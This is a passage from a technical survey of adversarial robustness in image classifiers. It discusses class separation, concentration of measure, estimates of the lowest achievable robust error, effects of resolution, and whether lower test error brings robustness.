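These figures exclude a few images that appear with conflicting labels. One SVHN image is labelled both 1 and 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images are labelled both cat and dog. All the remaining images with different labels are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

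### Gaps between samples and gaps between classes

The theorem covers every image a class could contain, but the measurements cover only samples. More samples can only narrow the smallest gap, and in high dimensions it narrows very slowly.

The true gap between the concentric spheres is 0.3, but if one draws a million points from each sphere at n = 500, the closest pair from different spheres is typically about 1.4 apart. Anyone who took 1.4 as the gap between the classes would think a budget of 0.6 was safe, which is four times the true limit of 0.15.

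The same problem occurs with real images. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random and measured the gaps again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest gaps were 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from the test set to the training set, both still above the required 0.062. MNIST also passed. But with random labels, all the classes have the same distribution, so the true gap is zero and no classifier can beat guessing on new images. A dataset can therefore pass this test even when no accurate classifier exists.

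Part of the reason is that ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value, so one differing pixel can put two otherwise similar images far apart. Yang and colleagues ran the experiment to show that gaps are wider with the true labels than with random ones, and on CIFAR-10 this is true of the smallest gaps. That is some evidence that the real classes are further apart than random groups of images, but it doesn't show how far apart they are.

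The random labels also give a rough idea of how thinly the training images cover the space. The average CIFAR-10 test image was 0.475 from the nearest training image with a different random label, about 15 times the usual budget. Nine in ten training images have a different random label, so the nearest training image of any kind is probably not much closer. A classifier that labelled only the space within the budget of each training image would therefore cover hardly any test images.

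Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove anything about the underlying distribution. They argue that if very similar images from different classes exist, they are too rare to turn up in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those test sets should still be possible. To demonstrate this, they trained networks with access to the test images. Robust accuracy on the test set was 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. So ordinary networks can represent a function that is robust around almost all these images. The result is weak evidence about new images, because a network can memorise labels it has already seen.

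A reviewer of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) objected, in NeurIPS's published reviews, that classes outside curated datasets are not well separated, because lighting and lenses vary and objects block one another from view. This is a serious objection to Yang and colleagues' definition, which a dataset fails to meet if even one pair of images from different classes is too close. Pal and colleagues' condition is less strict. If 1% of each class were within 2ε of another class, and δ were zero, a classifier with a robust error of at most 1% would still exist. How much the objection matters in practice therefore depends on how common such images are.

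### When the classes overlap

If some inputs could belong to either of two classes, no classifier can have zero clean error. The Bayes classifier, which picks the likelier class at every point, has the lowest possible. The classifier with the lowest robust error may put its boundary somewhere else. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) proves a limit on how far apart the two classifiers can be.

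A one-dimensional example shows why the boundary moves. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed, the first with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Between the two means, the Bayes boundary is at 1.66, where the densities are equal. An attacker with budget ε can move first-class inputs across a boundary t if they are above t − ε, and second-class inputs if they are below t + ε. The best boundary against this attacker is where the first class's density at t − ε equals the second's at t + ε. For ε = 0.5, this gives t = 1.92, which is 0.26 above the Bayes boundary. If both classes had the same standard deviation, the boundary would stay halfway between the means for moderate budgets.

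Morris and colleagues measure the departure by the Hausdorff distance. If it is 0.26, then every point that one classifier assigns to a class is within 0.26 of a point that the other assigns to the same class. They prove that, within any fixed, bounded part of the space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. An earlier result by Morris and Murray had ε^(1/(n+2)) instead, which is useless for images because it is 0.9985 when n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01.

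The theorem has several conditions:

- There are two classes, and the choice of classifier is unrestricted.
- The Bayes boundary may have corners but can't be more irregular than that.
- The densities are continuous, and at every point at least one of them is above zero.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

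The constants depend on the data and usually grow with the dimension. In the smooth case, the constant is proportional to the dimension n. A small colour picture has n = 3,072, so the bound is 3,072ε times a further constant. This bound could easily allow shifts that no one would call small.

The theorem requires some density to be above zero everywhere, which excludes classes separated by an empty gap. This exclusion is necessary because a boundary anywhere in such a gap gives zero clean error, as on the concentric spheres. If photographs leave most of the space of possible pictures empty, the theorem doesn't cover them either.

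The theorem limits how much a robust classifier has to differ from the Bayes classifier, but a small difference doesn't imply a low robust error. For two Gaussian classes with equal spread, the boundary halfway between them is the best one with or without an attacker, so the two classifiers are the same, but the robust error still rises with the attacker's budget.

### Existence without a method

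Building the classifiers in these proofs requires knowing which region each class occupies, or how likely each class is at every point. Nobody knows this for photographs. Pal and colleagues state that their results prove that a robust classifier exists but don't in general provide an algorithm for finding one.

Pal and colleagues do give a method for one special case, in which each class lies close to its own flat, low-dimensional subspace. The method writes an input as a combination of a few training images and takes the majority label among them. They prove that this label stays the same throughout a many-sided region around the input, which can include some large changes to the input. On MNIST the method labels about 97% of unaltered test digits correctly. But it assumes that the training images lie exactly on the subspaces, and they acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

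Morris and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for classifiers chosen from finite samples. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension n, roughly like ε^(−1.5n) or faster. At ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁵ samples in ten dimensions.

In 2020, there was still a wide gap between knowing that a robust classifier exists and learning one. Without access to the test images, the best of Yang and colleagues' networks reached a robust accuracy of only 52% on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

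## What measurements on real image data show

The theorems for imperfect classifiers apply to photographs only if photographs concentrate, meaning that every set with, say, 1% of the probability is close to almost all the rest. Nobody can check every set, so researchers testing this assumption have mostly searched for one that is far from most images. A single set like this is enough to limit what any such theorem could prove.

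### A half-space of handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST in 2018. They considered only half-spaces, meaning all the images on one side of a flat cut through the space of possible images. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the dataset varies most, then cut across it at the point that left 1% of the training images on the far side. About 1% of the test images also fell there, and the average distance from a test image to this half-space was 6.59 in the ℓ2 norm.

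If this half-space were a classifier's error set, the classifier would have a clean error of 1% and an average distance to the nearest error of 6.59. An ordinary network that Gilmer and colleagues trained had a clean error of 0.7% but an average distance of 1.3. An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues had a clean error of 1.4% and an estimated average distance of 5.0, which is probably somewhat too high because attacks can miss the nearest error.

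So no theorem can prove that every set containing 1% of the digits is, on average, closer than 6.59 to a random digit. On the concentric spheres, trained networks came close to the largest distance that their clean error allowed. On MNIST, the ordinary network reached only about a fifth of the distance that one simple half-space achieves, so it could become much more robust without making fewer errors.

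A sphere varies equally in every direction, but the first 100 or so principal directions account for most of the variation in MNIST. A cut across a direction with high variation can be far from typical images. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a cut across a direction with little variation. That half-space held only 0.01% of the images, but the average distance to it was 0.084. It had a hundredth as many errors as the earlier cut, and they were nearly 80 times closer.

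The average distance to the error set can be high even when a large minority of images are close to it. Mahloujifar and colleagues later counted the test images within fixed ℓ2 distances of a half-space chosen by the same method. The half-space contained 1.18% of the images, 3.92% were within 1.58 of it, and 23.4% were within 4.74. Both distances are large for images of this size, but most digits were more than 4.74 away.

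### Searching for a slow-growing set with boxes

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to estimate the concentration function, the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set of a given size can have. The main danger in searching for such sets is overfitting, because a sufficiently flexible set can fit between the training images so that its expansion looks tiny on them but is large on fresh images. They proved that counts on a sample are reliable if both the sets and their expansions are simple enough. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, which lacked this guarantee, the results were much worse on fresh images than on the training images.

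For the ℓ∞ norm, the search used boxes. A box sets a range for each pixel and contains every image whose pixel values all fall within those ranges.

1. For each training image, measure the distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour. A short distance means that the image is in a crowded region.
2. Take the most crowded share q of the images and group them into T clusters.
3. Draw a box around each cluster. The error set E is everything outside the boxes.
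4. Count the images in E and the images within ε of it. An image inside a box is within ε of E if any one of its values is less than ε from the end of the permitted range.
5. Adjust q to make the expansion as small as possible while E still holds the required share of images.
6. Repeat the counts on the test images.

An error in a region dense with images is close to many of them, so the errors should go where images are sparse. The required error rate was 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, roughly the error rate of good classifiers on unmodified images at the time.

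On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, E contained 1.15% of the test images and its expansion contained 7.24%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, expansion raised the share from 5.94% to 18.13%. If CIFAR-10 were as strongly concentrated as the spheres or the Boolean cube, the expansion of such a set would soon cover nearly all of the distribution.

Mahloujifar and colleagues then compared error sets with Madry and colleagues' networks at similar clean error. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53%, while an error set containing 14.2% of the images grew to only 29.2% when expanded. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the network's robust error was 10.7% and the expanded error set contained 8.3% of the images. They concluded that the MNIST network was close to the best possible.

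The search can't support that conclusion. The theorem in the 2019 paper guarantees that the estimate converges to the true value if the number of boxes and the number of images grow together and the search always finds the best boxes. The clustering step only finds fairly good ones. A better set may exist, so 8.3% is only the lowest robust error found, and the true minimum may be far below it. For the same reason, searches of this kind can refute strong concentration but can't confirm it. Even if every set tried had expanded to cover nearly all the images, a better search might still have found one that didn't.

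The CIFAR-10 estimate also overfit somewhat. With 40 boxes and a budget of 8/255, the expansion contained 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images.

### Half-spaces do much better

Prescott and colleagues returned to half-spaces in 2021, after proving that they are the best possible error sets for some Gaussian distributions, including under the ℓ∞ norm. A half-space contains the images for which a weighted sum of the pixel values passes some threshold. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε can change that sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A good half-space therefore needs weights whose absolute values have a small sum but still make the weighted sum of the pixels vary a lot from image to image.

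To find such weights, they started from the principal components and raised each component's weights to various powers, which shifts the emphasis towards the pixels with the largest weights. For each candidate, they set the threshold so that the half-space contained the required share of images, then kept the half-space with the smallest expansion. They could measure each expansion exactly because the distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula.

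They first tested both methods on artificial data with a known answer, 30,000 samples from a Gaussian in 784 dimensions. With a budget of one standard deviation, a set with 5% of the probability expands to at least 25.95%. The half-space search gave 26.4%, and the box search gave 89.8%. When the set had to contain half of the probability, every set the box search found expanded to cover all the samples. The box search therefore greatly overestimated how concentrated these data are.

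The table compares the two searches on test images. Each entry gives the share of images in the error set, then the share in its expansion.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
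| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the estimate of the lowest achievable robust error for a classifier with at least 5% clean error falls from 18.1% to 6.3%. Robust error is never below clean error, so the estimate can't fall much further, and concentration forces at most about one extra percentage point of robust error at this budget. On MNIST, the robust error of 10.7% that had looked nearly optimal was about six times that of a half-space of similar size.

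Prescott and colleagues identify three possible sources of error in such estimates: the best half-space may be worse than the best set of any shape, the search may miss the best half-space, and the sample may misrepresent the distribution. Only the sampling error could make the estimate too low, and it is small here because they measured each half-space on images not used to choose it. Across repeats with different data splits, the CIFAR-10 result typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points. Their conclusion that concentration does not explain the vulnerability of image classifiers is well supported for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the two other small-image datasets they tested. They did not test large photographs.

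### An error set is not a classifier

To turn an error set E into a classifier, one gives every image outside E its true label and every image inside E a wrong one. This requires knowing the true label of every possible image, and someone who knew that would have no reason to make errors in E. The searches prove that an error set with a small expansion exists, but Mahloujifar and colleagues and Prescott and colleagues both leave open whether any training method could produce a classifier with that error set.

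A half-space can also be an error set that no sensible classifier would have. An example is the set of the 5% of pictures that are brightest in the top left corner. This set expands slowly, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can brighten that corner by only 8 steps.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that the concentration function ignores labels. If someone relabelled CIFAR-10 at random, the half-space would still expand from 5.2% to 6.3%, although no classifier could then beat guessing on new images. In their example with two Gaussian classes, the slowest-growing error set of a given small size is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the boundary with the other. Any reasonable classifier gets those inputs right and makes its errors near the boundary, where they are close to many more inputs.

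They therefore restricted the search to sets that resemble the errors of real classifiers. For this they used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how a number of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that the most robust published classifiers got wrong had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over all test images was below 0.1.

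Zhang and Evans then searched for slow-growing sets whose average score is at least 0.17. For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8% and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they estimated a maximum robust accuracy of about 82%. Without the score requirement, the estimate was 90%. The best classifier at the time had a clean error of about 8% and a robust accuracy of 66%.

The classifier's clean errors alone would leave a robust accuracy of 92%. Concentration lowers this by 2 points, and the restriction on labels lowers it by another 8. The remaining 16 points of loss have some other cause.

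The 8 points may be an overestimate. The 82% comes from the best set that Zhang and Evans's search found, and a better search could only raise it, although they describe it as the most robustness one can hope for. Their search combined cubes, and box-shaped sets had already done much worse than half-spaces. The restriction also describes classifiers as they were in 2021, so it does not cover a later classifier that makes fewer errors or makes them on less ambiguous images.

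Another of their experiments suggests that the most ambiguous images explain little of a classifier's vulnerability to attack. They let a robust classifier abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty, and its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen to 60.7% if the classifier had failed under attack on every excluded image, so it must have failed on nearly all of them. But it also failed on almost 40% of the remaining images.

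### Counting unavoidable errors in pairs

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, accounted for the labels from the start. If an attacker can change a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 into the same image, a classifier must fail on at least one of them, because it can give that image only one label. The attacker can do this whenever the two originals are at most 2ε apart, by moving both to their midpoint.

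To apply this to a dataset with N images in each of two classes, draw a line between every 3 and every 7 that are at most 2ε apart. Then choose as many lines as possible without using any image twice. If this gives M pairs, every classifier fails on at least M of the 2N images:

least robust error = M / (2N).

With 1,000 images per class and 100 pairs, for instance, every classifier has a robust error of at least 5%, and some classifier achieves exactly 5%. By a standard theorem about such graphs, one can always remove M images so that no lines remain. Every remaining 3 is then more than 2ε from every remaining 7, so a classifier can safely label everything within ε of each remaining image.

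For distributions, the same idea becomes a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for moving probability between two inputs is 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise. The smallest total penalty is the share of the classes that can't be paired, and the lowest possible robust error is half the remaining share. Bhagoji and colleagues' result also covers attacks that a norm can't describe, such as erasing pixels. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extends it to a still wider range of attacks, explains how to find the best pairs with a standard matching algorithm, and suggests handling more than two classes by comparing each class with all the others.

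Unlike the searches for error sets, this method applies to perfect classifiers, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But for ℓ∞ attacks on image datasets, Prescott and colleagues report that the bound is close to zero. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes explain why. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so an attacker can make them identical only by changing each by at least 0.106, or 27/255. If changes are limited to 8/255, no two training images with different labels can be made identical, so the lowest possible robust error on the training set is exactly zero.

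The minimum robust error is zero on those 50,000 images, but it may be higher on the distribution they come from. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that Bhagoji and colleagues do not establish how the two errors are related. In high dimensions they can be very different. With a million points from each of the two concentric spheres, the method would give a minimum robust error of zero at a budget of 0.6, where the true value is one half.

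On average, the lowest robust error achievable on a sample is also no higher than the lowest achievable on the full distribution, because the best classifier for the sample can exploit gaps that more data would fill. A large value on a sample would therefore be strong evidence of a real limit, but a value near zero is only weak evidence against one.

### A limit from Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach, given how much the classes overlap. An attacker who can move inputs effectively increases this overlap. Suppose one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line and another between 1 and 2. A boundary at 1 gives a clean error of zero. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.1, the tenth of each class nearest the boundary is vulnerable, so the robust error is 10%, and moving the boundary doesn't lower it.

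Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, used this approach to estimate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which one can prove that the classifier's answer is correct and that no change within the budget alters it. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and Zhang and Sun regard this slow progress as consistent with their limit.

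If this limit came from the data, it would apply to every classifier, whether or not anyone could prove its robustness. But other classifiers had already exceeded it. The quoted certified results are for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The classifier that Tramèr compared with published detectors had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, and by 2024 the best classifiers had passed 70% at 8/255. A classifier's robust accuracy cannot be lower at a smaller budget, so all of these exceed 67.49% at 2/255.

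Researchers measured those accuracies by attacking the classifiers, and attacks can miss errors. But for the true accuracy behind the 79% figure to be below the supposed limit, the attacks must have missed errors on more than a tenth of all the test images. More likely, the estimated Bayes error is too high, or the limit reflects how hard it is to prove robustness rather than to achieve it.

A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), applies the approach to a weaker goal, in which a classifier may fail on a small share of the possible changes to an input. The limit is looser, equivalent to the limit on full robustness within a much smaller distance. The paper describes Bayes error as unavoidable inaccuracy in collecting or labelling samples, but wrong labels limit only a classifier's score on a test set.

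### The same pictures at higher resolution

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the cube assumes that each class's density stays below a low limit, instead of assuming concentration, so each class has to fill a substantial volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in 2026 on three image datasets, which they shrank to several sizes. VegSeed shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 shows 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each picture.

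They estimated the volume of a class by aligning a box with its principal components and making the box just large enough to hold all the sample images. They expressed the result as

volume = exp(−λn),

where n is the number of dimensions. For the average VegSeed class, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. It rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. Even a constant λ would mean that the volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. At λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072, the class fills about one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube.

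The density ceiling is then at least exp(λn), and the cube bound gives a guarantee only if the attacker's mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80, a typical value would have to change by half its full range. The attacks in the same paper needed mean squared changes of only around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or at most two or three steps out of 255 for a typical value. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for changes of any realistic size.

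The volume estimates depend on artificial images. A box has zero volume if it is fitted around fewer images than there are dimensions, and a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each image by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device and don't claim that the copies represent the class.

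Each class has 30,000 images, or about ten per dimension at 32 × 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96 × 96. With so few images per dimension, the box is too thin in many directions. This would raise λ by roughly 0.4 between the two sizes even if the data were independent and normally distributed, and these images are far from independent because they are altered copies of the same 300 pictures. So part of the measured increase in λ is probably an artefact. The conclusion about the cube bound is much safer, because a λ of 0.001 would make the bound vacuous for large pictures at realistic budgets.

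Classes also occupy a small volume mostly because images in general do. At 96 × 96, λ was 2.31 for all of VegSeed, compared with 2.91 for its average class. Most of the empty space therefore lies around the whole dataset rather than between its classes, where a robust classifier needs it.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 trained networks, which combined four architectures with four kinds of training or defence, at four picture sizes, for each of the three datasets. The defences were adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. For each network, they measured the size of the change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this change for the most robust network at the smallest and largest picture sizes, converted into steps out of 255 and into ℓ2 distance.

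| | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change per value, 64 × 64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Typical change per value, 400 × 400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 distance, 64 × 64 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| ℓ2 distance, 400 × 400 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. This is true of the change per value, which determines whether a person notices it, but the total ℓ2 distance goes up because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. A theorem that limits ℓ2 distance independently of the dimension, as the cube bound does for a fixed density ceiling, suggests that the change per value should fall by a factor of about six, but it fell by a factor of between two and five.

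The networks thus became more vulnerable per value, as concentration would predict, even though the data don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Results were similar for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra perturbation needed to force a chosen label becomes negligible in high dimensions, again assuming a density ceiling that doesn't grow with n. In their experiments, the relative extra perturbation fell with resolution on VegSeed and Food-30, though not steadily, and on ResynthDB it ended slightly higher than it began. Since the volume measurements contradict the density assumption, the theorem's agreement with the first two datasets is not evidence that it explains those results.

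These measurements don't show whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. Shafahi and colleagues' averaging argument for enlarged digits suggests that much of it comes from the networks. A classifier for 256 × 256 pictures could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64 × 64. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change. On VegSeed, fooling this combination on 90% of the images would therefore take a change of about 6.6 steps per value, the same as at 64 × 64, while the best network trained directly at 256 × 256 withstood only 2.2.

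The comparison is approximate because the small pictures were made by interpolation, not exact averaging. The combination would also lose some clean accuracy, which was typically lower at low resolution. This loss may matter most for ResynthDB, where shrinking may remove the fine traces that distinguish one image generator from another. But for seeds and food, the larger pictures contain everything that the small ones do, yet the networks trained on them were easier to fool.

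## Does lower test error bring robustness?

The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the concentric spheres could move their errors further from typical points only by making fewer errors. If the same were true of images, anyone who wanted a robust classifier could ignore attackers and work on reducing test error. People who say that robustness follows from better generalisation may mean that low error is necessary for robustness, that it is sufficient, or only that reducing it is the easiest way to achieve robustness. These claims need separate answers, and the answers depend on whether "error" means error on clean images or on images with added random noise.

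### Why low clean error is necessary

Robust error is never below clean error, so low robust error requires low clean error on any data. The requirement is much stricter for the spheres, where the theorem shows that even 1% clean error rules out robustness to small changes.

Nobody has shown that image classifiers need such low test error to be robust on photographs. By Prescott and colleagues' estimate of concentration for CIFAR-10, a classifier with 5% test error could have a robust accuracy of up to nearly 94% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Cutting its test error to 1% would raise that limit by about five points. Ordinary networks have a robust accuracy near zero at this budget, so something other than test error is limiting their robustness.

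### Equal clean accuracy, unequal robustness

Low clean error is not sufficient for robustness. Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network and the best classifier in Zhang and Evans's comparison both had a clean accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10, but their robust accuracies at 8/255 were 0% and 66% respectively. Adversarial training can improve robustness while lowering clean accuracy, as it did for Tsipras and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and for Madry and colleagues on MNIST.

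Comparisons like these change several things at once, such as the network's size and the training method. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) kept both fixed and varied only the number of training images, from 250 to 40,000. Adding images lowered the test error. They then attacked each trained network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

For ordinarily trained networks, the share of successful attacks hardly changed as test error fell, whether the images were letters generated from computer fonts, handwritten characters or small pictures of clothes. A budget of 0.3 is very large, so the attacks may have succeeded too often for any improvement to show. But on photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the change needed to fool the network, and reached the same conclusion.

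Attacks on adversarially trained networks, however, succeeded less often as test error fell, so more data helped when training included perturbed images.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

Clean error mattered on the spheres partly because the attack stayed on the sphere, where the test points also lie. An ordinary attack on an image has no such restriction. Stutz and colleagues measured how far these attacks move from the data manifold, the set of all images that the data-generating process can produce. They used the font dataset because they knew exactly how its images were generated. The process picks a letter from A to J and one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letter.

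For each adversarial example from an ordinary attack, they searched for the nearest image on the manifold that showed the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved it nearly at right angles to the manifold, towards images that the process never produces.

They also built an attack that can't leave the manifold. It changes the settings that generate the image, such as the angle of rotation, but keeps the letter fixed, so the true label stays the same. Nobody knows the equivalent settings for real images, so they trained a generative network on each class of real images and had the attack change that network's inputs. A person can usually describe the change, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

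These on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell, most clearly on the fonts and the handwritten characters. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so it is an ordinary test error found by deliberate search. Training on such examples also lowered test error, especially when training images were few.

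The match is not exact, since attacks on the spheres found on-manifold errors that had not appeared in 20 million test points. The spheres' manifold has 499 dimensions, while Stutz and colleagues' attacks change between six and ten numbers. Concentration is weak in so few dimensions, which may be why a modest fall in test error protected many more images.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

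In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) analysed a model simple enough to show when clean error is a good guide to robustness. In this model, the true label of an input x is the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of its values, and a trained classifier predicts the sign of v·x. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves w·x unchanged.

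A consistent attack has to move at right angles to w. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the most it can change v·x is ε times the length of v⊥, the part of v at right angles to w. It can therefore succeed exactly when

ε‖v⊥‖ ≥ |v·x|.

Now suppose the inputs are Gaussian in n dimensions, with equal spread in every direction and a typical length of 1. Then v·x has a standard deviation of ‖v‖/√n. If θ is the angle between v and w, the share of inputs open to a consistent attack is

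2Φ(ε√n · sin θ) − 1.

The classifier is wrong only in the wedge between its boundary and the true one, so its clean error is θ/π. A clean error of 1% means an angle of about 1.8 degrees. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, about 14% of inputs are then open to a consistent attack. If the clean error is 0.1%, the share falls to 1.4%. In this model, the share of vulnerable inputs falls in proportion to the clean error, and a perfect classifier has no consistent adversarial examples.

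The usual measure of robust error hides this, because it also counts attacks that change the true label. At ε = 0.1, these attacks succeed on almost every input, even against the perfect classifier.

The vulnerable share still depends on the dimension. At a clean error of 1%, it rises from 14% in 3,072 dimensions to 78% in 150,528, the number of dimensions in a 224 by 224 colour picture.

Clean error is a good guide to robustness here because the inputs vary in every direction. Suppose instead that one corner pixel is black in every image and has nothing to do with the true label. The classifier can give that pixel any weight without changing its answers on clean data. A large weight makes v⊥ long, so an attacker can change the answer by brightening the pixel slightly. Clean error can still be zero, and more clean test data won't reveal the problem.

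A simple remedy for a linear classifier is to penalise large weights during training. The penalty removes the weight on the black pixel without reducing clean accuracy. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest such a penalty, with a norm chosen to match the attacker's.

### Accuracy from patterns that people can't see

Ordinary training may also lower clean error in ways that make a classifier easier to fool. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. They call a useful feature robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst change within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. Training only for accuracy doesn't penalise a classifier for relying on non-robust features.

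To show that they exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from them.

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and choose a new class at random, say "ship".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "ship". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "ship".
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset made this way, then test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

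To a person, the labels in this training set look random. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, but the new network reached 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, the corresponding figures for the two kinds of training were 87.9% and 96.6%.

In a harder version, a fixed rule determines the new class, so every dog might become a ship. The visible shape of a dog then predicts "ship" throughout training, and a network that relied on shapes would get almost every real dog wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. The faint patterns that the attack adds must therefore also occur in real images of the new class, and networks learn them even when the visible shapes suggest a different class.

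Ilyas and colleagues also analyse pairs of Gaussian classes, where one can calculate how such a feature affects both kinds of error. Suppose one feature averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a clean error of 2.3%. The best classifier uses both and has a clean error of about 4 in 100 million. But an ℓ2 change of 0.25 easily reverses the second feature. Under this attack, the classifier that uses both features fails on practically every input, while the one that uses only the first has a robust error of 4%.

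As in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, the attack counts as causing an error only because people judge by the robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon.

They accept that non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful about real images, and Goh, who found that the random relabelling lets a small amount of robust information through.

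Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a more general objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built images containing only robust or only non-robust features, and used them to train networks in several ways. One was ordinary supervised training with labels. Another trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images without labels, and then fitted a simple classifier to what the model had learned. They expressed each result as a share of the accuracy the same method reached on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features gave 65% with supervised training but only 14% with the diffusion model. Robust features gave 88% and 86%.

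Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to supervised training. This weakens the claim that these features are as real as the ones people use. But people usually train classifiers with supervision, and there the shortcuts do raise accuracy, so lower clean error still need not bring robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues also altered the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. In their tests, ordinary training on those images gave a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues found only limited robustness when they used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, so removing fragile features from the data may not be enough to make a classifier robust.

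### A training set moved to the wrong sphere

The spheres provide another case of errors that a test doesn't detect. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a network on up to 65,536 points from two concentric spheres. The network classified fresh points well, but when they moved every training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere, which changes its true label, the network misclassified them all.

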